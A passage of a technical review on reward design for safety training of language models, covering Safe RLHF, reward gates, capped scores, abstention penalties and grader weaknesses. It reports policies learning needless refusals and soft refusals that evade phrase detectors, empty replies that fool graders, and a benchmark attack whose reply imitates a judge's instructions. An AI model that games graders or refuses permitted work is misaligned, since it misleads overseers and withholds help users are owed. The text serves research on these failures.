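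Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and took four responses to each. A reasoning model graded every response as safe or unsafe, then graded the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. Safe-completions improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same on harmless and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on the harmless and unclear prompts, and by more than a point on the malicious ones.

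The large gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the grading scale. A flat refusal scores 1 and a response with useful alternatives scores up to 3, so the scale favours the same redirection that the training reward encouraged.

Human reviewers provided a more independent test. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared two responses without knowing which model wrote each one or seeing OpenAI's policy. The table shows the share of responses they considered safe and how often they found each model's response more helpful.

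| Model | Safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled test, safe-completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. In the controlled test, safe-completions also cut the share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe by a third. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is less informative because those models differ in much more than safety training.

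The automated grader found the safe-completions model slightly less safe than the model trained to refuse in one category, malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor, because the new model's unsafe responses to malicious prompts were less severe overall. The formula could produce this pattern, since a complete answer with a small violation might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, which earns a higher reward than a redirection worth 0.6.

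These results support the whole package, including the new fine-tuning examples. They don't show that a product works better than a sum or a gate, because the researchers did not compare these formulas. The evidence is stronger for better refusals than for fewer needless ones, since the improvement on harmless prompts was small. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless, the controlled models were about equally safe, and the new one scored roughly 0.5 points higher for helpfulness.

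### Llama 2's gate

Meta used a gate for its Llama 2 Chat models in 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for safety ($R_s$) and helpfulness ($R_h$), which Meta combined as follows:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15,\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses with a safety score below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. A low threshold rarely penalizes good answers, but it misses more of the harmful ones.

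Whether a prompt is tagged affects needless refusals more than the threshold does. Suppose the safety model gives A a score of 0.90 and the refusal C a score of 0.98. If the cleaning question is untagged, both replies pass the gate and A gets the higher reward because it is more helpful, but if the question is tagged, the reward depends only on safety, so C gets the higher reward however useful A is. Tagged prompts recreate the reward that led Zhou and colleagues' policy to refuse, although also training on untagged prompts may limit the effect.

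The formula can also reward an unsafe response more than a harmless one. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 falls below the threshold and receives a reward of 0.14, while a harmless but useless reply with a helpfulness score of 0.05 receives 0.05. Meta rescaled the scores before training, but the rescaling preserved their order. A developer can avoid this problem by giving every response that fails the gate a lower reward than any response that passes.

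### Safe RLHF and limits on average cost

Safe RLHF (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. Crowdworkers ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A refusal can therefore rank higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness, without crowdworkers having to decide which matters more. They agreed with one another on 69% of the helpfulness rankings and 67% of the safety rankings, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

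The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $r$, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model $c$, which gives more harmful responses higher costs. A limit on cost requires a meaningful zero, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. The researchers therefore also had crowdworkers label each response as safe or unsafe, and added this term to the cost model's training loss:

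$$-\log \sigma\big(z\,c(x,y)\big), \qquad z = +1 \text{ if the response is unsafe and } -1 \text{ if it is safe.}$$

The term pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le b.$$

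The limit $b$ was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two. To enforce it, they introduced a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on cost:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] - b\Big).$$

Training alternates between two steps. The policy learns to increase $r - \lambda c$, subject to the usual KL penalty, and then the algorithm updates the multiplier:

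$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda \exp\big(\alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar{c} - b)\big).$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a learning rate, which was 0.04 in the last two rounds. $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above the limit, which increases the penalty on harm, and falls when the average is below the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight.

The multiplier rises faster than it falls. Starting from $\lambda = 1$, ten updates with the average cost 2 points above the limit would raise it to about 4.0, while ten updates at 2 points below would lower it only to about 0.55. In real training the policy responds after each update, so the changes would be smaller. But a policy that has become too cautious may still take a while to recover, so a developer should check the refusal rate after any sharp rise in $\lambda$.

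Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, and reduced its harmful responses on their test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less put too little emphasis on harmlessness, weights of 5 or more put too little on helpfulness, and weights of 1 and 2 still gave worse results than the adjustable multiplier. The evaluation focused on categories of harm and attacks on the model, so it provides little evidence about needless refusals.

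A multiplier that can fall also makes some grader errors less damaging. In the table of four formulas, the wrongly flagged answer A scores −1.00 when $\lambda$ is 2. If the policy has stayed well within its limit and $\lambda$ has dropped to 0.3, A scores about 0.62, which is again higher than B and C. However, the lower multiplier equally reduces the penalty for a response that really is harmful.

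### Why an average limit permits violations

A policy can meet a limit on average cost while some of its responses remain harmful, because very safe responses, including refusals, offset the harmful ones. For example, if nine responses have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 6, the average is −3, the limit in Dai and colleagues' later rounds.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for safe responses offsetting harmful ones in the average cost. Near the end of its Safe RLHF training run, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe. The paper's own method replaces each cost with $\max(c, 0)$ and requires the average of these values to be zero, so a safe response adds nothing and cannot offset a harmful one. With this change, only a few responses per batch remained unsafe.

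Counting negative costs as zero should also reduce the reward for needless caution. Suppose A has a cost of −1, the refusal C has a cost of −6, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Under Safe RLHF, A gains 0.5 from its low cost and C gains 3. If A leads by 2 points on helpfulness, the refusal wins by 0.5. If negative costs count as zero, neither reply gains anything and A wins by 2. This benefit follows from the formula, but the experiment on unsafe responses did not test it.

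A developer can also limit needless refusals directly. The cost could be 1 when the policy refuses a harmless prompt and 0 when it answers, with the average cost limited to 3%. The reward for answering then rises whenever the refusal rate exceeds 3%. But if questions about household chemicals make up 3% of the harmless prompts, the policy could refuse all of them and still meet the limit. A separate limit and multiplier for each topic would prevent this. The cost also has to cover evasive answers.

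### Later versions of Safe RLHF

Researchers still use the average limit as a standard formulation. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses it in an experiment with a 70-million-parameter language model. Most later work changes how training enforces the limit or how strong a guarantee the limit provides.

Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished policy will meet its cost limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the policy will meet the limit with high probability. A 2026 method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its response.

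Other researchers have tried to simplify the training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that training a reward model, a cost model and a policy takes a lot of memory and computation, so it adapts the constraint to direct preference optimisation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

None of these changes to the constraint corrects a biased cost model. If the cost model treats ordinary chemistry as harmful, stricter enforcement will make the policy refuse ordinary chemistry more reliably.

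### Capping each score

A developer can also stop rewarding a score once further increases no longer improve real quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tested this idea in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), using GPT-2, an early language model, and a dataset of everyday conversations. Their reward had two components, one measuring how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply and the other measuring whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures as a proxy for real quality.

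When the model was trained on either component alone, quality rose at first and then fell. The component's score at that peak is called the "proxy point". The best pair of caps for training on both components differed from the two separate proxy points because the components are correlated. Finding the caps one at a time can therefore give the wrong values.

Their most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each component at its proxy point $\theta_i$:

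$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_i] = \theta_i \text{ for each component } i.$$

Each component has its own multiplier, between −1 and 1, which rises when the component's score is below its target and falls when the score is above it. Training raises the score when the multiplier is positive and lowers it when the multiplier is negative. This method ended with higher quality than training with fixed weights, and it was more stable when the researchers trained for three times as long.

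The targets had to be fairly accurate. When they were 10% too low, quality improved faster at first but levelled off sooner, and when they were 10% too high, the policy over-optimised. A simpler approach, which maximised the combined scores under a ceiling for each one, performed worse. Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that this approach made training less stable.

If a reward model favours refusals, safety is the natural score to cap, because above some level a higher safety score may reflect only more apologies and warnings. Suppose A has a safety score of 0.85 and C has 1.0. If the reward stops counting safety above 0.8, both replies get the same credit for safety and A wins because it is more helpful. This cap applies to each response separately. The targets used by Moskovitz and colleagues apply to averages, so very high scores on some responses can offset low scores on others.

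Finding the right cap requires a measure of real quality, such as occasional human ratings during training. It can also take many runs, although Moskovitz and colleagues found good targets within a single longer run by adjusting them as it progressed. Their experiment used only a small model and two components. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a reward model based on a language model. It repeated the search for the proxy point several times and used the most conservative result, which is sensible when the estimates vary.

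### Different rewards for reasoning and the answer

A developer can reward a model's reasoning and its final answer differently. Kim and Kumar did this in the 2026 study that found reasoning was often a "rubber stamp". On harmful prompts, they rewarded the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. They expected that considering the dangerous reading of a prompt would make the model better at recognising harmless prompts.

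The reward for the answer was one minus its harmfulness score from a moderation tool. The reward for the reasoning was its harmfulness score from the same tool, capped at 0.3 to remove the incentive to make the reasoning as harmful as possible. On harmless prompts, the reward was the average of a general reward model's score and an AI judge's helpfulness rating.

When Kim and Kumar added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole output, the answers soon became about as safe as they could, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. Kim and Kumar then left out samples whose answers already had the maximum safety score. After this change, the reasoning became less harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers tended to occur together in the starting model.

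Applying each reward only to its own part of the output solved the problem. GRPO, the algorithm that compares several responses to one prompt, calculated separate averages and standard deviations for the reasoning and the answer. A response could therefore gain credit for its reasoning and lose credit for its answer, or the reverse.

The final model, SEAR-1.5B, best balanced resisting attacks on harmful prompts with answering harmless prompts that look risky. The overall score combines the two rates and has a maximum of 1.

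| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| SEAR-1.5B, separate rewards | 0.930 |
| Same model, both rewards added together | 0.910 |
| Same model, reward for answer safety only | 0.892 |
| TARS-7B, a larger model from earlier work | 0.909 |

This score is a quadratic mean, $\sqrt{(a^2 + b^2)/2}$, where $a$ is the rate of resisting attacks and $b$ the rate of answering harmless prompts. It is lenient towards models that do well on only one of the two. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, but it would score 0 under the harmonic mean that OpenAI used for Rule Based Rewards.

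SEAR also gave safer answers when an attacker replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. On one set of harmful prompts, its answers averaged a safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.894 for the summed rewards and 0.869 for the reward on answer safety alone. These are modest gains on a small model. Kim and Kumar acknowledge that other kinds of exploration might reduce needless refusals more than looking for the most harmful interpretation does. This kind of reasoning may also be unsuitable to show to users.

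### Checking responses after training

If retraining is impractical, a developer can correct refusals while the model is in use. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write a first response, then estimates whether the prompt called for a refusal, using fixed rules and a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. If the estimate strongly conflicts with the response, the system either substitutes a fixed refusal or asks the model to try again with extra guidance. In tests on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, correct refusals rose by 12 to 44 percentage points on every set of harmful prompts. Needless refusals did not fall consistently. On XSTest, they rose by 3 to 10 points for all three models. On OR-Bench, a second set of harmless prompts, they fell from 55% to 46% for one model and changed by only a few points for the other two. The method is much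 better at adding missing refusals than at removing needless ones, because the system can insert a refusal itself, but a model asked to try again may still refuse.

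## Empty answers, hedging and "I don't know"

Policies also learn to give non-answers to harmless questions. A policy asked for the capital of Yugoslavia might reply with a single colon, say that the region's history is complicated, or say "I don't know". The first two replies are always faults, but a rule against "I don't know" has to account for whether the model could have named Belgrade.

### Empty replies that graders reward

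When one of their training runs collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the grader was rewarding empty replies (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if they matched. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the grader marked them as correct even though they consisted only of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:".

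The researchers then gave ten replies of this kind, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, to a range of graders. They used five question sets, three of them in mathematics. None of the replies contains an answer, so a sound grader would reject them all. The table shows the percentage each grader accepted, on average and for its worst combination of reply and question set.

| Grader | Average | Worst case |
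|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Retrained 7B grader | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Claude 4 Sonnet correctly graded about 95% of the answers in VerifyBench, a public test of graders, but accepted a blank space as the solution to 57.7% of the problems in one mathematics set. Asking the grader to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed effects. This lowered the average rate of wrongly accepted answers for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for the 7-billion-parameter version from 12.6% to 40.4%.

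To fix the fault, Zhao and colleagues had a language model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on both sets. The fragments included none of the ten test replies, so the grader had learned more than a list of phrases to reject. It also agreed with human graders as often as GPT-4o did. A grader trained on the ordinary examples alone accepted the test replies only 1.1% of the time on average, so most of the improvement came from those examples. The fragments mainly lowered the worst-case rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

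A simpler fix is to give the grader only the response and the reference answer, without the question. On one set of school arithmetic problems, this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and graders often can't judge those answers without the question.

Graders that compare two replies without a reference answer have a similar weakness, although exploiting it took a deliberate attack. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models", programs that give the same reply to every prompt, to three benchmarks judged by GPT-4. Replies that only asked for a high rating won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. Another reply imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so that the judge read a made-up task and two empty outputs in place of the real ones.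 It won 76.8% after the benchmark's adjustment for length, and an automated search for a better opening raised this to 86.5%. The best verified real model won 57.5%.

Keeping the judge's exact instructions secret and publishing only paraphrases did not stop the constant reply, which still had a 92.1% win rate with a Llama 3 judge. A filter for improbable text also failed, missing the version with the 76.8% win rate. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an elaborate reply by chance, and a program can catch any constant reply by checking whether a policy gives the same text to unrelated prompts.

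Newer graders still give flawed work too much credit. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a language-model judge that over-scored solutions with a plausible approach or a correct final answer, where experts deducted points for missing steps. In two cases the judge identified the student's main error and still gave too high a score. Accuracy varied widely between recent models. On 224 model-written solutions, the mean squared error of DeepSeek-V3.2's scores was nearly six times that of Gemini 3 Pro's. These solutions were real attempts, so the results don't show how newer graders treat a bare colon. A developer can test this by submitting a blank, a colon and a stock opening as answers to every prompt in the test set.

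### When guessing pays

Right-or-wrong grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing scores better than saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is why models still state falsehoods confidently after training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below an answer with invented content. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published by the same team in *Nature* (2026), repeats the argument.

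A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs $k$. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p - k(1-p)$ on average. This is more than 0 when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With $k = 1$, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with $k = 3$, when it is more than 75% likely. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ on average in the first case and $0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$ in the second. Right-or-wrong grading is the case $k = 0$, where the threshold is zero and every guess is worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues state the same rule in reverse, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a threshold of $t$. (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

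Paying for abstention has a similar effect to penalising errors. If "I don't know" earns $a$ instead of 0, the threshold becomes $(a+k)/(1+k)$.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several values of $a$ on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model answered factual questions using retrieved documents, earning 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. Before training, it answered 48.8% correctly and 43.5% wrongly. The table shows the results after training, with thresholds calculated from the formula.

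| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

In the first row, "I don't know" counts as an error, which effectively bans it. The policy stopped abstaining and gave twice as many wrong answers as it did with a reward of 0, while correct answers rose by 3.7 points. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0 to +0.5 was a worse trade-off, since it reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points but correct ones by 6.1.

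Wei and colleagues consider 0 the best reward for "I don't know". They measure success as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also counts "I don't know" as 0. If their measure gave each "I don't know" half a point, the +0.5 reward would score higher, at 51.6 against 49.2 for the 0 reward.

The formula describes what an ideal policy would do. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the incentive doesn't ensure that a model knows its chance of being right. A fixed penalty also trains the model for a single threshold, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that changing how heavily errors count generally requires retraining.

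Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and penalty in each prompt, so that one model can adapt to different values. But the studies reviewed in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) have found that models respond only weakly to a stated penalty, even after reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt. How a prompt offers the option to abstain can matter more than the penalty. In one of those studies, an explicit instruction about "I don't know" made Llama 3 8B answer far fewer questions.

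### When the policy stops answering

A penalty for errors can also push a policy into abstaining on everything. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores $-k$ with $k = 3$, and abstaining scores 0. A policy that is right 60% of the time averages −0.6 if it answers every question, so answering less often across the board raises its reward. That shift also affects easy questions. If the policy is right 95% of the time on some of them, it loses an average of 0.8 points for each one it stops answering.

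*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that this drift can continue until almost no answers remain. This requires that answering everything loses points on average and that the decisions on different questions depend on shared parameters. If $q$ is the probability of answering, the reward's influence on the decision and the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting model are both proportional to $q(1-q)$, so both disappear as $q$ approaches zero. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards 0, which looks like progress. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training stopped the model from answering questions that it could still solve within ten steps.

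GRPO creates a second problem because it rescales rewards within each group of responses. If seven of eight responses abstain and one answers, the answer's rescaled reward is $+\sqrt{7}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{7}$ if it is wrong, whatever the value of $k$. When answers are this rare, a penalty of 3 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold falls from 75% to 50%.

Che and colleagues avoid both problems by having the policy answer every question during training and report its confidence $c$. The reward adds a term for correctness to $1 - (Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of this second term is highest when $c$ equals the true probability of being right. In deployment, the system replaces any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold with "I don't know", so the developer can change the threshold without retraining.

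### Graders that teach needless abstention

Even a well-chosen penalty fails if the grader rejects correct answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the policy abstained on the vast majority of questions. It answered only 3.6% of questions incorrectly, but its score of −3.6 implies that it answered almost none correctly either. The rules probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, which would have made answering seem riskier than it was.

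*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows that a few wrong verdicts from a grader can have a large effect. In 814 training runs, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions. They received 1 point if the grader accepted the answer, 0 if it rejected it and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering scored better on average only when the chance of acceptance was above 50%. One grader, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70% to 80% of the answers at its default setting, including many wrong ones, and the models trained with it learned to answer every question.

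The researchers then made this grader strict enough to accept only 35% of answers. After training with it, Llama 3.1 8B replied "I don't know" for 98% of the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that it had named correctly before. It still named almost all the capitals of present-day states. The 750 training questions included twelve about former states that the model had answered correctly, and the grader had rejected eleven of those answers.

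To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance took a less strict grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, and set its verdicts on those twelve answers by hand. The policy abstained on 5% of the former capitals it knew when they accepted all twelve answers, and on 90% when they rejected them all. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss, because an equally strict grader with random errors produced similar rates. A majority vote of five graders did not help either, because the graders tended to reject the same answers.

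When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know" during generation, the policy gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had previously answered with "I don't know", so it had not forgotten them. Blocking the phrase directly tests whether an "I don't know" reflects a lack of knowledge, because abstaining is justified only if the resulting answers are mostly wrong.

### Missing evidence

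In retrieval systems, a model answers from documents supplied with the question, so it should say "I don't know" when those documents don't contain the answer. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to answer when the documents contained the evidence and give a fixed refusal when they did not. For each question, they made an unanswerable version by replacing the relevant documents with irrelevant ones. The correct response received a bonus, and anything else, including a needless refusal, received an equal penalty.

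They also tried an extra reward for relevance, which compared how relevant the model's reasoning was to the question with how relevant the best single document was. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

| Training | Refuses when evidence is missing | Refuses when evidence is present | Refuses when irrelevant documents accompany the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 9.9% | 17.0% |
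| Without the relevance reward | 94.6% | 35.9% | 46.9% |
| With the relevance reward | 90.3% | 28.2% | 36.3% |

The middle row has the best results on questions without evidence, but also by far the most wrong refusals. The relevance reward reduced wrong refusals but left them at more than twice the original rate. It also improved accuracy when evidence was present, from 43% before training to 54%. The refusal rates are approximate, because on one question set the reported shares of correct answers and wrong refusals add up to more than 100%.

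Needless refusals increased even though the reward penalised them as heavily as wrong answers. One likely reason is that refusing is again easier to learn than answering. If a third of the training questions lacked evidence and the model got half of the others right, always refusing would be correct as often as always answering. A developer can make always refusing less accurate than always answering by including fewer unanswerable questions.

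### Rules that depend on what the model can answer

A blanket ban on "I don't know" removes both evasion and honest abstention, as the first row of the *TruthRL* table shows. A better rule penalises "I don't know" only when the model could have answered. If the model was given retrieved documents, the developer can check whether they contained the evidence. For questions answered from memory, developers usually sample the model many times to see whether it can answer.

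Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and treated the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct. They gave "I don't know" a reward of 1 on those questions. This raised the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones from 20.8 to 27.4 points when added to right-or-wrong grading, but lowered it from 37.2 to 32.7 when added to the three-way reward. They attribute the drop to outdated samples, since the samples were drawn before training and the model's knowledge changed during it.

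*TIAR* (2026) estimates the model's ability during training instead. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempted answers in a group that are correct, "I don't know" earns $1 - 2\hat{p}$, which ranges from 1 if every attempt fails to −1 if every attempt succeeds. The threshold for answering stays at 50%, as with a fixed reward of 0, but the reward gap between the right choice and the wrong one doubles. If every response in a group abstains, there is no estimate, so this reward can't by itself get a policy that has stopped answering to start again.

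Yue and Vance's method needs neither an answer key nor a grader. They sampled the untrained model repeatedly and rewarded the policy for giving the answer that most samples agreed on, or for abstaining when the samples disagreed. On new questions, the average result was within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with the answer key, and the policy kept about nine in ten of the former capitals. In their data, answers with strong agreement were about six times as likely to be right as wrong, though a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

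### Checking whether a reply is responsive

A responsiveness check tests whether a reply addresses the question, whether or not its answer is correct. A program can first reject blanks, punctuation-only replies and identical replies to unrelated prompts. A grader then classifies the rest. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses three labels: "answer", "abstain" and "unanswerable", the last for replies claiming that the question lacks the necessary information. The grader is instructed to ignore correctness and not to attempt the question itself.

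The labels help only if the reward uses them. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a grader to sort replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, but gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for both of the others, so a wrong guess still scores no worse than not answering.

Hedged replies don't fit these labels well, so the developer should decide in advance how to count them. "Probably Belgrade" commits to an answer, so the grader can mark it as one. "Belgrade or Zagreb" should not get full credit, or the policy will learn to list candidates. A remark about the region's complicated history should get less credit than a plain "I don't know", because it doesn't answer the question and hides that it doesn't. A blank should also get less credit than "I don't know", and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* counts blanks as errors.

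Questions with several parts need a check for each part. Suppose a user asks, "What must I never mix with bleach, and what should I do if I already have?" The grader can check whether the reply names at least one dangerous product and whether it says what to do next, quoting the words that meet each condition. "Cleaning products can be dangerous, so always read the label" is on topic but meets neither condition. A reply that only names ammonia meets one, so it should score higher than the vague reply but lower than a full answer.

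*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends that graders score accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness separately, with a brief reason for each, and that developers compare a sample of the scores with human labels. Completeness works better as a minimum requirement than as one score added to the others, because an almost empty reply can score well on conciseness.

The grader also needs testing, which the developer can do by pairing each reply with a question from a different prompt and running the check again. A sound grader should reject nearly all the mismatched pairs. If a reply still passes, either it is too general to be useful or the grader is faulty.

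## How constraints are gamed and what they can damage

Once a rule is part of the reward, training exploits its gaps just as it exploits a reward model's errors. The policy can follow the rule's wording without answering the question, or develop a fault that no rule covers. Strong pressure against refusing can also change behaviour that has little to do with refusals.

### Refusals without refusal phrases

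The simplest rule against needless refusals deducts points whenever a program finds a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help". Suppose the deduction is 2 points, and the reward model again scores replies A, B and C to the cleaning question at 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. The table adds two replies with invented scores. One is reply A with a sympathetic opening, and the other is a soft refusal, which declines without saying so.

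| Reply | Phrase found? | Reward without the rule | Reward with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full answer) | No | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| "I'm sorry you had a scare", followed by A | Yes | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| B (vague advice) | No | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C (refusal) | Yes | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| "Combining chemicals is dangerous and can injure people." | No | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Reply B passes because it contains no refusal phrase and only tells the user to read the label. The soft refusal also passes and now gets the highest reward, so the policy would learn to keep refusing without the apology. The full answer with a sympathetic opening ranks last. A minimum length would not help, because the policy could pad the soft refusal with general safety advice.

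The reward R1 that Yao and colleagues tested has the same gap, since any reply without a refusal phrase earns the full 1.5 points when the prompt is harmless.

*Refuse without Refusal* provides the closest evidence on this problem, although it used supervised fine-tuning rather than a penalty. It trained one version of Llama 3.1 only on reasons for declining. When asked how to blow up a house, that version gave a proper refusal without a stock phrase, replying that this is illegal and dangerous and suggesting professional help for problems with the home.

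For harmless questions, the researchers instructed a language model to separate real answers from "pseudo-compliance", meaning partial refusals and overly cautious replies. Its verdicts agreed well with human raters' (kappa 0.81). The experiment shows that a model can refuse without stock phrases, but not how quickly it would learn to do so if those phrases were penalised.

A developer can detect this kind of gaming by tracking refusal phrases and full answers separately. If the share of replies with a refusal phrase falls from 30% to 5%, but the share of full answers rises only from 60% to 65%, other unhelpful replies have replaced most of the lost refusals. The remedy is to reward the content of the answer and keep the search for refusal phrases out of the reward. The search then remains useful for monitoring, because training doesn't directly reward the policy for evading it.

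A more capable grader also helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies against one grader and checked the results with three strong judges from different model families. Stronger training graders gave the policies much less undeserved credit, but still gave them some.

### Faults that the rules leave out

Even a perfect grader checks only what the rules list. In the same experiments, the rubric omitted some important faults, and the policy improved on the listed criteria but became worse overall. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

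This is the basis of the argument that patching never ends. Each new rule removes one way of getting undeserved reward, but the reward model keeps its other errors, and training moves the policy to whichever of them gives the most reward. In the table above, a rule that also caught soft refusals would move the policy to B, and a rule against vague advice would then move it to A. Patching ends in this example because only three bad replies outscored A. A real policy can write a practically unlimited number of replies, and nobody knows how many bad ones outscore a good answer.

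In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting the reward model solves the problem. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply to patients as a counsellor and, in a separate run, to write short stories. In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Neither habit is a fault in a single reply or story, so a developer would be unlikely to write a rule against it in advance.

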